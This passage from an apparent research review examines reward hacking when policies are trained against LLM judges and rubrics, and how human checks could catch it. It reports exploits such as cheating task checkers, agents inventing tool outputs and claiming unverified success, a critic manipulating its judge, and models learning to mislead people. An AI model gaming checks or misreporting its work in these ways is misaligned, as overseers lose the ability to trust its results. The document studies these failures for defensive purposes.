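Rubric dropout, which leaves out a random share of the criteria at each training step, takes much less compute because it needs no extra calls to the judge. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) left out 30–50% of the criteria, using the same selection for every attempt in a group. On science questions, a stronger judge's score for an 8-billion-parameter policy fell 21.5 points from its peak under ordinary training and 16.4 points with half the criteria left out. Dropout slows the decline because no single trick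 raises the reward at every step, but a trick that fools the judge still raises it on average. The peaks were close, at 67.5 and 69.8, so a developer who can tell when to stop training gains little from dropout.

### Penalising faults

Rubrics mostly reward the presence of content. The obvious correction is to subtract points for faults, but these criteria need careful wording. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) points out that a safety criterion such as advising the reader to see a doctor still rewards content, and a policy can meet it by adding a standard disclaimer.

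Penalties also have to grow with the number of faults. In the earlier example, a long answer with eight topics and four false statements beat a short, accurate one with five topics, because only the first false statement lost it a point. If every false statement loses a point, the short answer wins by 5 to 4. But if the judge misses three of the four, the long answer wins again, by 7 to 5. Penalties therefore reduce the reward for padding but increase what the policy gains when the judge misses a flaw.

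Fan and Yoon instead penalise padding by multiplying the rubric reward by (1 + *Q*)/2, where *Q* is the lowest of the answer's scores for relevance, coherence and concision, so a badly padded answer can lose half its reward. There is little direct evidence that penalties help. Shao and colleagues' comparison removed the new criteria for faults and for good features together, so it doesn't isolate the penalties' effect.

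### Correcting the judge's known weaknesses

If a developer has examples of a trick that works, they can change the judge itself. Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, do this without retraining, for reward models that output a single number. Such a model turns a text into a list of numbers *h*, its internal representation, and computes the reward as *w* · *h*, where *w* is a fixed list of weights. Liu and colleagues take pairs of a good answer and a flawed one that the model wrongly preferred. The average difference between the two representations gives a direction associated with the trick. They then remove that direction from the weights:

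*w*_new = *w* − *αPw*

Here *P* picks out the part of *w* that lies along the directions found for several tricks. Setting *α* = 1 removes that part completely. The chosen values, between 1.1 and 2.5, go further, so the model penalises what it used to reward.

The study tested eight reward models on pairs of answers that differed by one of 13 tricks, such as citing a fake authority or removing the caveats from legal advice. Before editing, one model preferred the legal answer with caveats only 21% of the time. Editing the models raised their accuracy on the targeted tricks by 21.1 points, 13.7 points more than the better of two fine-tuning methods. Accuracy on the other tricks rose by only about one point on average. The main evaluation used fixed pairs of answers, not policies trained against the edited models. The method doesn't apply directly to a judge that writes its verdict in words.

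Gupta and Joshi describe a retraining trial that did include reinforcement learning. Researchers fine-tuned a judge to reject short strings that had fooled it. Over ten runs, the average number of wrongly accepted answers fell from 655 to 42, and the policy no longer collapsed into producing such strings. But a new search found other strings that the retrained judges accepted 9–31% of the time. The policy can still find new exploits, as it could when Lyu and colleagues blocked a known pattern.

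### Replacing opinion with checks

Grounding moves part of the decision from the judge to a procedure whose result does not depend on a model's opinion. Suppose a paper claims that its method is three points more accurate than an older one and that this matters for medicine. A program can rerun both methods and recompute the difference, but the judge still has to decide whether it matters for medicine.

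*FactReview* (2026) describes how to rerun a paper's code safely. An agent works out the necessary command, runs the code in an isolated environment and logs everything. It may fix a missing file path or software package but may not change the experiment. The result counts as evidence only if the data set, measure and model all match the claim, which rules out a successful run on an easier data set.

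Recomputing tables takes fewer resources. If a table lists accuracies of 81, 84 and 90 and gives their average as 87, a program can calculate that the average is 85. Such checks would reward a policy for keeping its numbers consistent, which AI reviewers' scores barely do. A program can also look up each cited paper, as in InternReviewer's training, but judging whether the paper supports the sentence that cites it usually takes a language model. In Shao and colleagues' run, turning off a separate reward for citations made little difference to performance.

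The developer's software has to run these checks, because a policy can make up their results. Ding and colleagues describe agents that invent a tool's output instead of calling the tool. They also cite an audit in which a research agent claimed success on all eight of its tasks, though none had been verified.

*Review the Code, Not the Story* (2026) proposes building peer review around such checks. Authors would submit a package of code. Before human reviewers saw the paper, the conference would run the experiments, look for results written directly into the program, and link each claim to its evidence. For expensive experiments, the conference could run a smaller test.

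Programs that check results have loopholes too. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, examined 1,860 computer tasks and found ways to cheat in 22% of them. Their repair first moves the checker to a separate environment that the agent cannot alter. Then, in repeated rounds, a model that can read the checker's source code attacks it, and another model patches it. They keep a patch only if it passes a review, the patched checker still accepts known honest solutions, and a fresh agent can solve the task honestly.

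They used GPT-5.6-Luna for the repairs on 102 tasks and had stronger models attack the result. The table gives the share of Claude Opus 5's attacks that succeeded.

| Version of the checker | Honest attempts | Attacks without hints | Attacks with the checker's code in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 99.3% |
| Moved to a separate environment | 94.4% | 30.1% | 96.1% |
| One repair, with patch checks | 93.8% | 24.5% | 83.3% |
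| One repair, without patch checks | 83.0% | 18.6% | 72.5% |
| Repeated repair, with patch checks | 91.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% |

Repeated repair blocked most ordinary attacks while rejecting few honest solutions. A single repair without the patch checks was stricter but rejected more honest solutions. An attacker who could read the code still succeeded more than half the time. The repair loop needs known honest solutions and a way to tell cheating from success. Computer tasks usually provide both, but when the task is to judge a paper's importance, telling cheating from success is the problem the repair was meant to solve.

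### Why another model is not an independent check

Checks of this kind cannot assess much of scientific quality. If a study has a badly chosen control group, rerunning it reproduces the misleading result. A language model or a person has to judge whether a comparison is fair, how far a conclusion extends beyond the data, and whether a question was worth asking.

Ding and colleagues argue that a reviewer from the author's own model family is not an independent check. Training teaches a language model to write text to which it assigns high probability, and judges tend to give probable text higher scores whatever its quality. The policy's natural style can therefore raise its score above what its science deserves. Calibrating the judge shows how uncertain it is but gives it no new information. Copies of one model can debate and still agree on an error that they all rate as plausible. Ding and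 colleagues examined 24 research systems, nine of which ran a closed loop of proposing and testing ideas. Only one of those nine had outside validation, and that system used physical experiments and predates language-model agents.

A related judge can still teach a policy something, even if it cannot show when the improvement has stopped. Goel and colleagues' policy improved with a frozen copy of itself as the judge. DR Tulu gained 4.4 points when the model it started from served as both judge and rubric writer, compared with 5.7 points with GPT-4.1 models in those roles. Kohli's results suggest that the argument also applies across model families, since judges from different companies made nearly as many of the same mistakes as judges from the same family.

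Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove a related limit. Suppose a checker accepts 100 answers, which might all be correct or might include 30 wrong ones. The rewards are the same either way, so the policy learns the same things and the training records look the same. No monitor that uses only those records can distinguish the two cases, and no correction based on them can guarantee fewer wrong answers without risking the loss of correct ones. This applies to the KL penalty too.

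The proof assumes a fixed checker that never rejects a correct answer. It rules out a guarantee of success, but a method could still succeed by chance. Information from outside the checker removes the limit. In Moya and colleagues' experiment with a language model, the checker's reward rose while correctness fell. They then added audits that showed whether some of the accepted answers were really correct, and using the results to adjust training reversed the decline in correctness.

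In mathematics, a more careful program can often carry out the audit. In research, some errors survive automatic repair. For example, almost every judge overrates certain bold claims, no judge mentions certain design flaws, and rubrics omit requirements that no writer thought of. Correcting these errors requires labels from a source that doesn't make the same mistakes, and for most judgements about science, people are the only such source.

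## What people can check, and what each check can catch

If a review agent gives a plan a score of 0.6, a person can disagree with the number but can't show which part of it is wrong. A specific criticism, such as "the plan has no sample-size calculation", is easier to check because anyone can read the plan and see whether it's true. People can check a judge's verdict that a plan meets a particular criterion in the same way. The argument for human verification is that if people correct these statements before the policy learns from them, they remove the errors that the policy would otherwise exploit.

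Outsiders can rarely rerun the reward today. Ding and colleagues point out that developers who release a research agent usually publish the policy and its training data, but not a reward that others can rerun. A rubric helps, especially if the judge has to explain its verdict on every criterion, as in the runs by Mahmoud and colleagues.

Single verdicts are indeed easier to check than totals. But whether correcting them prevents reward hacking depends on which verdicts people check.

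### Five places to check

People can check the rubric before the policy writes anything. They see the research goal and the criteria, and sometimes the paper the criteria came from. For *PaperBench* (2025), a test of whether AI can replicate machine-learning papers, two engineers drafted each rubric and one of the replicated paper's original authors verified it. This took many tens of hours per rubric. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) had one person write each rubric, a second review it and a third make final changes. All three had strong technical backgrounds but were not necessarily specialists in the topic.

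People can repair a faulty criterion instead of discarding it. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) describes a procedure in which a language model flags criteria that look ambiguous or combine several demands, and an expert then keeps, rewrites, splits, merges or deletes each one. Splitting is especially useful for a training reward because it targets partial satisfaction, the most common kind of wrong credit in Mahmoud and colleagues' runs. If "a control group and a sample-size calculation" becomes two criteria, a plan with only the control group is less likely to earn both points.

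People can also correct the judge's training data. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, did this for CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that criticises code. Contractors put a subtle bug into an AI-written program, described it, and were supposed to confirm that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. They then rated three AI critiques alongside their own description. Because they knew where the bug was, they could tell when a critique had missed it. The researchers trained a reward model on the ratings and used it to train the critic, so bad critiques stayed in the data as examples of what to avoid.

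Once the judge has reviewed a paper, people can check its criticisms. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had scientists do this for papers in their own subfields. The scientists first decided whether each criticism's main point was correct. They rated the significance of the correct criticisms, then judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for those with at least some significance. *ReviewScore* (2025) uses a narrower test. A criticism fails if it is wrong about the paper or rests on a false premise, and a question fails if the paper already answers it. In a sample of ICLR reviews, 15.2% of the criticisms and 26.4% of the questions failed.

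Deleting a wrong criticism changes the reward only if the software calculates the score from the individual verdicts. With a rubric, the deletion restores the point the plan lost. If the agent writes an overall score directly, nobody knows how much the wrong criticism lowered it, so the developer has to ask for a new score.

To check credit, a person reads the verdicts in the plan's favour, along with the criterion, the judge's explanation and the relevant passage. If the passage doesn't meet the criterion, the plan loses the point before the score is used to train the policy. Checkers, like the judge, can be too lenient. The experts in the study by Goel and colleagues generally accepted a rubric item if the plan addressed it at all, even imperfectly, so checkers need strict instructions.

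Finally, an expert can read the finished paper or plan and assess it without seeing the rubric or the judge's review. If the expert rejects the work during training, the developer can withdraw the reward for it. After training, the developer can only return to an earlier version of the policy or train again.

How much an expert can catch depends heavily on what they get to see. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) tested a language model as an auditor of AI-run research projects, half of which had a methodological fault such as training on the test data. The model's accuracy was 51.4% with only the paper, about the same as guessing, and 74.0% with the code and logs as well. A human auditor would probably have similar trouble with the paper alone. In some of the projects, the AI system had used only part of the data, or made up data, without mentioning this in the paper.

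### Which errors each check removes

| What people check | Wrong criticism | Wrong credit | Missed flaw | Requirement missing from the rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric | Some, by clarifying criteria | Some, by splitting or clarifying criteria | Rarely | Yes, if someone thinks of it |
| Judge's training data | Fewer in future | Fewer in future | Fewer in future, for the kinds of flaw in the data | No |
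| Criticisms | Yes | No | No | No |
| Credit | No | Yes | Only if it concerns a credited criterion | No |
| Finished work | If the expert corrects the score | If the expert notices | If the expert notices | If the expert notices |

Checking the AI reviewer's criticisms is the most familiar of these tasks, but it mainly removes wrong criticisms, which are usually the least dangerous errors in training. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their review that training stalls or collapses when a checker instead accepts wrong answers that the policy can learn to produce.

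*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) reports an extreme test of wrongly rejecting correct answers. The checker rejected every answer written in English, which at first included nearly all the correct ones. One model learned to answer in Chinese, and another learned to add repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at the task, but later than usual. The damage lasts longer if the policy can't get around the rejection. For example, a judge that rejects every plan for a qualitative study gives the policy no way to learn which qualitative studies are good.

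Wrong criticism can also encourage hacking indirectly. In the rewriting experiments, AI reviewers lowered their scores for cautious wording more than they raised them for bold wording. If a review agent criticizes an honestly limited claim as "too narrow", a person can strike out that criticism and reduce the pressure to exaggerate. But the agent may lower the paper's score without writing the criticism down, and this check can't catch that.

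Reward hacking mostly depends on the judge giving wrong credit and missing flaws, and neither appears in its list of criticisms. People given a finished list also tend to edit it rather than add to it. McAleese and colleagues' contractors often deleted an AI critic's comments but less often added their own. Even an accurate list can leave out most of what another reader would object to. In Kim and colleagues' study, one AI reviewer raised only 27.1% of the points that a given human reviewer had raised, and a second human reviewer raised 25.8%. Asking checkers to write down a plan's main flaws before they see the judge's review would help, though they would then have to read the whole plan.

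### One review, checked five ways

Suppose a policy is asked to plan a study of whether a sleep app improves students' exam marks. Its plan compares 200 students who get the app with 200 who don't, uses the exam mark as the main outcome, and includes a sample-size calculation in an appendix. The plan includes a commitment to control for all relevant confounders but doesn't list any. It also excludes students who stop using the app from the analysis, so the app group will contain only students who liked it enough to continue.

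The rubric has five criteria worth one point each.

| Criterion | Judge's verdict | Is the verdict right? |
|---|---|---|
| Has a comparison group | Met | Yes |
| Controls for confounders | Met | No, this is wrong credit |
| Calculates the sample size | Not met | No, this is wrong criticism |
| Fixes the main outcome in advance | Met | Yes |
| Measures sleep with a wearable device | Not met | Yes, but a good plan doesn't need one |

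The plan scores 3/5 = 0.6. The judge says nothing about the students who stop using the app, and no criterion covers them.

Someone who checks only the criticisms finds the calculation in the appendix and restores the point, which raises the score to 0.8. The correction is fair, but a misleading study now scores higher. Someone who checks only the credit removes the point for confounders, which lowers the score to 0.4. Checking both returns the score to 0.6, which is still an improvement because the policy now earns its third point for a real calculation instead of an empty promise.

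If an expert had checked the rubric before training, they would probably have deleted the criterion about the wearable device. The judge's original verdicts would then give a score of 3/4 = 0.75. The expert might also have added a criterion about students who drop out, but only if they had thought of it. Adding the corrected verdict on confounders to the judge's training data doesn't change this plan's score, but it may stop the judge from accepting the same promise in later plans.

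An expert who reads the whole plan could notice that leaving out the dropouts spoils the comparison, and set the reward to zero. If nobody notices, the other checks can't make up for it. The plan scores 3/4 = 0.75 once the unnecessary criterion is removed and every remaining verdict is correct, which is more than the judge originally gave it.

### What checking would cost

The following illustrative calculation uses assumed numbers and the earlier example of an empty promise about confounders, which had an exposure of 3.1 wrongly rewarded papers per training step. In the main runs by Lyu and colleagues, policies did not exploit any pattern with an exposure below 1.92.

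Suppose people check a random share *c* of the rewarded papers and catch a share *d* of the exploits among them, and each exploit they catch loses its reward. Then

new exposure = old exposure × (1 − *c* × *d*)

If checkers catch three quarters of the exploits they see, *d* is 0.75. To bring 3.1 below 1.92, *c* must then be at least 0.51, so people have to check about half of all rewarded papers. If the policy writes 256 papers per step and the judge rewards 40% of them, a run of 300 steps produces 30,720 rewarded papers. Checking 51% of these for an hour each takes about 15,600 hours (nearly nine years of full-time work for one person), compared with 225 hours for Goel and colleagues' whole expert study.

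An hour may be too little for a full paper. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* reports that reviewers in a trial at the medical journal BMJ took 109 to 117 minutes on average. That pace would nearly double the hours needed. Checking a single verdict is much faster. Kim and colleagues' scientists rated 2,960 criticisms in 469 hours, or about 9.5 minutes each. If people checked only the credit for controlling confounders, and each verdict also took about 9.5 minutes, the total would fall to about 2,500 hours.

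The share of exploits that people catch matters even more than the time. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, sent 607 BMJ reviewers papers with nine major errors planted in each. On average, the reviewers found 2.58 to 3.0 of the nine, or about 30%. At that catch rate (*d* = 0.3), checking every rewarded paper would still leave an exposure of 2.2. Below a catch rate of 38%, no amount of checking would reach the threshold. But those reviewers had to look for any error in a whole paper. Someone who only has to decide whether a plan names any confounders should do much better, so a catch rate of 0.75 is plausible for checking credit but optimistic for checking finished work.

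The formula may understate the benefit of checking because it counts only the rewards that checking removes. Lyu and colleagues explain that training reinforces a pattern, on average, only if the judge accepts it more often than the typical attempt in its group. In this example, the judge accepts 60% of the empty promises and 40% of all papers. If people check half the rewarded papers, the effective acceptance rate of the promises falls to about 37%, which is below 40%, so training would begin to discourage them. On a harder task where the judge rewards only 20% of papers, people would have to check about 89% of the rewarded ones to get the same effect. Both figures assume that a paper earns either the full reward or nothing, but most review agents give graded scores.

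### Checking fewer papers, earlier

Few developers could pay experts to check half of the rewarded papers. A smaller sample can still be worthwhile if each exploit found changes how the judge treats later papers, as well as the reward for the paper being checked. Suppose 10% of rewarded papers contain a particular exploit. If people read 40 of them at random and catch three quarters of the exploits they see, they have a 96% chance of finding at least one. Repeating this every 25 steps takes 480 hours over the run.

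The developer can then add the exploit to the judge's training data or write a new criterion. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) shows how to write criteria automatically, by turning experts' comments on research proposals into criteria that penalise faults, such as listing papers in a literature review without comparing them. Sampling has to continue after such a repair, because the policy may learn another exploit.

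Moya and colleagues use the sample more directly, adjusting training to make the errors found in audits less likely while trying not to slow the rise in accepted answers. They tested this on a small model that had to replace a sequence of digits, with a checker that tested only the last two digits. After ordinary training, the checker accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% of all answers were correct. Auditing a random quarter of the accepted answers raised correctness to 95.2%, nearly as high as the 97.2% reached by auditing all of them. These audits were always right and the task had one obvious exploit, so people checking research would need a larger sample for the same effect.

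The method estimates the errors without bias only if every accepted answer has a known chance of being checked and the software gives more weight to errors in answers that were less likely to be checked. If people check 5% of papers, each exploit they find counts 20 times. In the confounder example, they would find only about one exploit every nine steps, so the corrections would be very uneven.

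Checkers can find more errors per hour by concentrating on criteria that the judge has only recently started to credit, because wrong credit was especially common there in Mahmoud and colleagues' runs. Some of the sample should still be random, and some should be whole papers read without the rubric, since checkers can't find a requirement missing from the rubric by checking credits.

Checking rubrics before training takes even less work, because one correction to a rubric affects every attempt at that goal. *RubricArmor* (2026) notes that repairs made only during training leave the rubric's defects in place. Goel and colleagues' machine-learning training set had 6,872 goals with ten criteria each. If each criterion took two minutes, experts could check them all in about 2,300 hours. At 20 hours per rubric, which is less than *PaperBench* needed, checking them would take more than 137,000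 hours, so only a quick check is realistic at this scale.

Experts can also read papers the untrained policy writes and check the credit the judge gives them. In the illustration, a pattern at the 1.92 threshold would appear in about 1.9% of rewarded papers at the start. People who read 200 of those papers and caught three quarters of the exploits they saw would have a 94% chance of finding any given pattern that common. Reading them would take 200 hours, compared with 15,600 for checking half the rewarded papers throughout the run, and the developer could correct the judge before the policy learned from the mistake. This check would miss tricks that the untrained policy almost never uses, which people could find only by continuing to check during training.

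## What the evidence says about human verification

The most direct test of human verification would train two copies of a policy on the same research tasks with the same AI reviewer. One copy would learn from the reviewer's verdicts after experts had corrected them individually, and the other would learn from the uncorrected verdicts. Independent experts who had seen neither the rubrics nor the verdicts would then score papers from both copies. A search in late 2026 found no published experiment of this kind. Existing studies test parts of the argument, such as whether people can recognise a wrong criticism and whether detailed feedback trains a better model.

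Cost is one reason for the gap. McAleese and colleagues describe a similar experiment as the ideal test of CriticGPT. It would compare code from two policies, one trained on ratings from people who had the critic's help and one on ratings from people who did not. They considered this too expensive, so they assumed that if people catch more bugs, the policy trained on their ratings will write better code. They explain that this assumption could fail because a critic can remove some human biases but introduce new ones, and a consistent bias in the ratings could make training worse.

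A good experiment would also need a third run, in which the experts spend the same number of hours on something else, such as writing better rubrics. Otherwise a better result might show only that expert time is useful.

### Training with an AI critic

The closest controlled comparison uses a second AI in place of the human checker. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Brown-Cohen and Kenton, 2026) trained a policy to solve competition mathematics problems, with a language model as the judge. The judge decided whether each solution was right, and its decision was the reward. In the ordinary run the judge read only the solution, while in the debate run it also read a critic model's attack on the solution. The researchers measured the policy's real accuracy against the correct answers.

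In the ordinary run, the policy's accuracy peaked early and then fell, while the judge's reward kept rising. In the debate run, accuracy reached a higher peak and stayed there. Training on the judge's decisions gave a lower peak accuracy than training on the correct answers, and the critic closed about 45% of that gap. For example, if those peaks were 60% and 80%, training with the critic would peak at 69%.

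This is good evidence that specific criticism during training can reduce reward hacking, because the researchers measured the outcome against known answers. But it may be weak evidence of how much people could achieve. People could check only a sample of solutions, while the critic read every one and learned alongside the policy, so it could adapt to new tricks.

The critic also learned to manipulate the judge. It pointed out real mistakes, but it added bold text, capitals and emphatic claims that the solution contained a catastrophic flaw. In preliminary runs with no limit on the length of its visible output, the critic fooled the judge and the policy's accuracy collapsed. Brown-Cohen and Kenton therefore capped the length, but the cap may have prevented some substantive criticisms.

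Wrong criticism is usually the least dangerous error in training, but not when the critic is rewarded for persuading the judge. People could help by checking the critic's points before the judge reads them. Brown-Cohen and Kenton would instead have people design the rules of the debate, audit the results and revise the rules, but not assess individual outputs.

### Can people tell when detailed feedback is wrong?

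Human reviewers also make many errors of detail. In the ReviewScore sample described earlier, about one criticism in seven and one question in four were misinformed. AI reviewers are not clearly worse. When Kim and colleagues combined their scientists' ratings of correctness, significance and evidence, GPT-5.2's criticisms scored 60.0%, compared with 48.2% for the best-rated human reviewer of each paper. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best-rated human reviewer, but their correct ones were more often significant and well supported.

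The comparison probably favors the AI reviewers in one respect, because they were limited to five criticisms per paper and could leave out doubtful ones. They averaged 4.2 criticisms, while the human reviews averaged 8.8. A training judge that has to give a verdict on every item in a rubric can't be selective in this way.

Three weaknesses explained most of the AI reviewers' incorrect criticisms, and they call for different checkers:

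- The AI reviewers lost track of material in long papers and supplementary files. Almost any careful reader can correct such an error by finding the missing passage.
- They didn't know the methodological conventions of a subfield. Only someone who works in that subfield is likely to notice.
- They treated minor issues as serious. Correcting this takes judgement, and two experts may disagree about it.

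Pairs of AI reviewers also overlapped more in their criticisms than pairs of human reviewers did (21.0% compared with 3.1%), so a second AI reviewer would add fewer new points than a person would.

The strong training judge used by Mahmoud and colleagues agreed with human graders about as closely as human graders had agreed with each other in earlier studies. So if one expert overrules a good judge on one rubric item, the expert may not be much more likely than the judge to be right.

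Even so, the corrections could be valuable, because an expert's occasional mistakes are less predictable than a model's systematic ones and so harder to exploit. This benefit disappears where people and models make the same mistake, such as overrating confident writing.

McAleese and colleagues found that contractors agreed more about the quality of a critique when they had a description of a known bug in the program. Critic models trained only on ratings of code without inserted bugs did much worse in automated tests. The researchers suspect that lower agreement between raters had produced a worse reward model. The contractors usually rated their own bug descriptions higher than independent raters did.

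For research, this suggests having checkers rate the AI reviewer's comments on some plans with known flaws, such as a missing control group. Those ratings would probably train the judge better than ratings on plans whose flaws nobody knows.

### People working with an AI critic

In OpenAI's first study of this kind, Saunders and colleagues (2022) trained models to criticise summaries, and the criticisms helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. Two years later, McAleese and colleagues studied criticism of code. Their contractors reported a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each program. They sometimes worked alone and sometimes started from CriticGPT's comments, which they could keep, edit or delete.

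| Reviewer | Coverage of serious problems | Invented or trivial problems |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor alone | Lowest | Fewest |
| CriticGPT alone | Similar to the team | Most |
| Contractor with CriticGPT | Much higher than the contractor alone | In between |

The contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in more than 80% of cases when the bugs were inserted on purpose, and in 63% when the errors were natural. McAleese and colleagues attribute the contractors' weaker performance mostly to shorter reviews, but also to the difficulty of the bugs and gaps in the contractors' knowledge of particular software libraries. They think it must be possible to find people who would beat the model.

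The contractors removed many of the model's false claims but didn't raise its coverage, which fits the earlier point that people given a finished list tend to remove items rather than add them.

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated as flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second contractor reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the second contractor decided that the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without critiques, second contractors gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of answers first rated as flawless.

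The comparison overstates how much the critic helped, because the 24% covers only answers in which the critic had reported something. Some contractors may also have believed a wrong critique. But the critic had trained almost entirely on code, and it still helped people find errors in these mostly non-code tasks, whose data had already passed a human check. Human-approved data can therefore contain many errors that another reading would reveal.

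A developer also has to decide how long the critic's list should be. Longer critiques caught more bugs and contained more false claims. McAleese and colleagues controlled the length by generating 28 partial and complete critiques for each program and keeping the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + *k* × number of comments

A larger *k* favours longer critiques. The researchers do not know which setting would train the best policy. Since missed flaws usually do more harm in training than wrong criticisms, a long list that people then prune seems the better choice. However, if each criticism takes 9.5 minutes to check, as in Kim and colleagues' study, ten extra comments on a paper would add more than an hour and a half of work.

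*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025), a randomised study of about 20,000 reviews at ICLR 2025, made the opposite choice. It used a language model to comment on human reviews, and told the model to question a reviewer's request for something already in the paper only if it was certain the reviewer was wrong. That caution makes sense for busy volunteers, who may stop reading after one false alarm, but a paid checker can tolerate more of them.

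AI can also show people where a problem occurred. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Tianjian Li, Chuanyang Jin and colleagues (2026) built a test from 169 transcripts of AI agents doing machine-learning research. Each transcript contained reward hacking, such as writing fake result files or training on the test data. The agents cheated unprompted in 41 transcripts, and the researchers inserted the cheating afterwards in the other 128. A typical transcript had more than a million characters and 264 commands, only one of which was part of a hack.

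The best monitor, Claude Opus 5, found 73% of the hacking commands in an average transcript, and 70% of the commands it flagged were hacks. Checking only the flagged commands would save a person a lot of reading, but they would not see the 27% of hacks that the monitor missed. Every transcript contained a hack, so the test does not show how often the monitors would wrongly flag an honest agent's commands.

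### Does detailed human feedback train better models?

There is better evidence that detailed feedback improves training in general. Zeqiu Wu and colleagues (2023) had people mark faults in particular passages, trained separate reward models for different kinds of fault, and reported better answers than they got by training on overall preferences. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) used marked passages differently. Annotators read pairs of answers to difficult questions about reviews, news stories, Wikipedia pages and AI papers. They highlighted passages they liked or disliked, selected reasons from a list, and said which answer was better overall.

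Llama-3.1-8B, which had written the answers, then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time. If an annotator marked a vague claim in the second sentence and a wrong number in the fifth, the model first fixed the claim, producing version 1, and then the number, producing version 2. Training then taught the model to prefer version 1 to the original and version 2 to version 1. The 277 marked answers produced 1,303 pairs of consecutive versions.

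Four people compared answers from the resulting models. The table gives each model's Elo rating. The larger a model's rating lead over another, the more likely people are to prefer its answer.

| Training pairs | Elo rating from people |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1383 |
| The preferred and the rejected answer | 1465 |
| The original and a version with the first disliked passage rewritten | 1525 |
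| The original and the fully rewritten version | 1612 |
| Each version and the next | 1634 |

The step-by-step method leads ordinary preference training by 169 points, which corresponds to winning about 73% of comparisons. The test used only 40 questions, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 4 to 247 points, or 51% to 81% of comparisons. Annotators spent most of their time reading, so marking the answers added little work. They took 455 seconds to mark and compare a pair of answers, and 419 seconds to compare them without marking.

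It is less clear that the annotators' marks caused the gain. The better methods also included a rewriting step that ordinary preference training lacked. A model that marked and rewrote its own weak passages might have improved as much, but CH-Wang and colleagues had not yet tried that. The annotators also barely agreed about which passages to mark, although they agreed moderately about which answer was better. CH-Wang and colleagues point out that annotators did not have to mark every fault, so someone who left a passage unmarked might still have accepted another person's criticism of it, but nobody checked this.

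The study also doesn't test reward hacking. The model learned from a fixed set of text pairs, so there was no judge whose errors it could learn to exploit over hundreds of training steps. Neither study of marked passages compared a proxy reward with an independent measure of quality as training continued.

Specific human input can also help research agents without training them. In another experiment in *Aligning Autoresearch*, an agent designed tests meant to be hard for AI models but still valid. One test asked whether an author's reply resolved a reviewer's criticism. When a person gave the agent a one-sentence goal, a model that had not helped design the test scored 81 out of 100 on it. When a person gave detailed instructions and a selection of source material, the same model scored 39.1 on the resulting test. The source material may explain much of the difference, and the people were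 directing the work rather than verifying a judge's verdicts. Still, the result suggests that a specific correction helps more than a general complaint.

### Learning the rubric from expert writing

In the main training experiment in *Aligning Autoresearch*, the policy wrote sections of scientific papers for a reward from an LLM judge. The researchers first removed a section, such as the introduction, from a good published paper and had a language model write a replacement. LLM judges preferred the replacement to the original in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on which models wrote and judged. When the judges used rubrics that a language model had generated for each paper, they preferred the replacement every time.

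The rubrics failed because they were long checklists of the paper's content. A section that restated the whole paper met more criteria than a selective one. Mahmoud and colleagues found the same fault in medical rubrics.

Tianjian Li and colleagues fixed the rubrics using expert writing instead of expert verdicts. One language model wrote rubrics from instructions that another model repeatedly revised so that the rubrics would score human-written sections above model-written ones. On held-out papers, the average score rose from 3.4 to 5.0 for human-written sections and fell from 7.6 to 2.7 for model-written ones. The new rubrics rewarded concision and a clear focus on the section's purpose.

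They then trained a 27-billion-parameter policy on these rubrics. After the first round of training, they looked for new rubrics that still separated the policy's writing from the human originals, and trained on those too. They kept a third set only for evaluation. A score of 10 means the policy did as well as the human authors.

| Rubrics | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| First set, used in training | 8.1 | 11.3 |
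| Second set, used in training | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| Third set, not used in training | 8.4 | 9.6 |

The gain was 3.2 points on the first set and 1.2 on the third. This suggests that some of the apparent improvement was specific to the first rubric, although the third set was also harder because it targeted the remaining weaknesses. A developer who looked only at the first set would have concluded that the policy wrote better than the human experts.

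In a small blind test on their own papers, the researchers preferred the trained policy's sections to the untrained model's by 16 to 2. That result is unlikely to be luck. But the researchers had developed the method themselves, and they compared the policy only with the untrained model, which a policy trained on ordinary rubrics might also have beaten. The test shows that the writing improved, but it doesn't show that expert-based rubrics reduced hacking.

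The same recipe raised the rubric score from 2.8 to 8.2 for stories, but only from 2.7 to 4.0 for Wikipedia sections. The researchers suspect that the training judge was too weak for the Wikipedia task. In a separate comparison of judges on stories and Wikipedia sections, the weakest judge ranked a model's writing above the human originals even with the improved rubrics.

No person verified any verdicts in this work, but it shows that existing expert writing can reveal which criteria are wrong or missing, using almost no expert time. The approach needs a large supply of work that is reliably better than the policy's. Published papers meet that need for prose, but they are a less reliable standard for scientific soundness, since about half of the papers in SCORE's tests failed to replicate.

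### When training makes errors harder to catch

The calculations in the previous section assumed that people keep catching the same share of exploits throughout training. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, report that this share can fall. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy trains against a reward that imitates people's judgements. The researchers used RLHF on two tasks and had people judge the policy's answers from before and after training.

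In the reading task, the policy chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students could run a program and had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. The training reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests available and 0 otherwise, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

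| Task and training reward | People's error rate, before → after | Wrong answers that people accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
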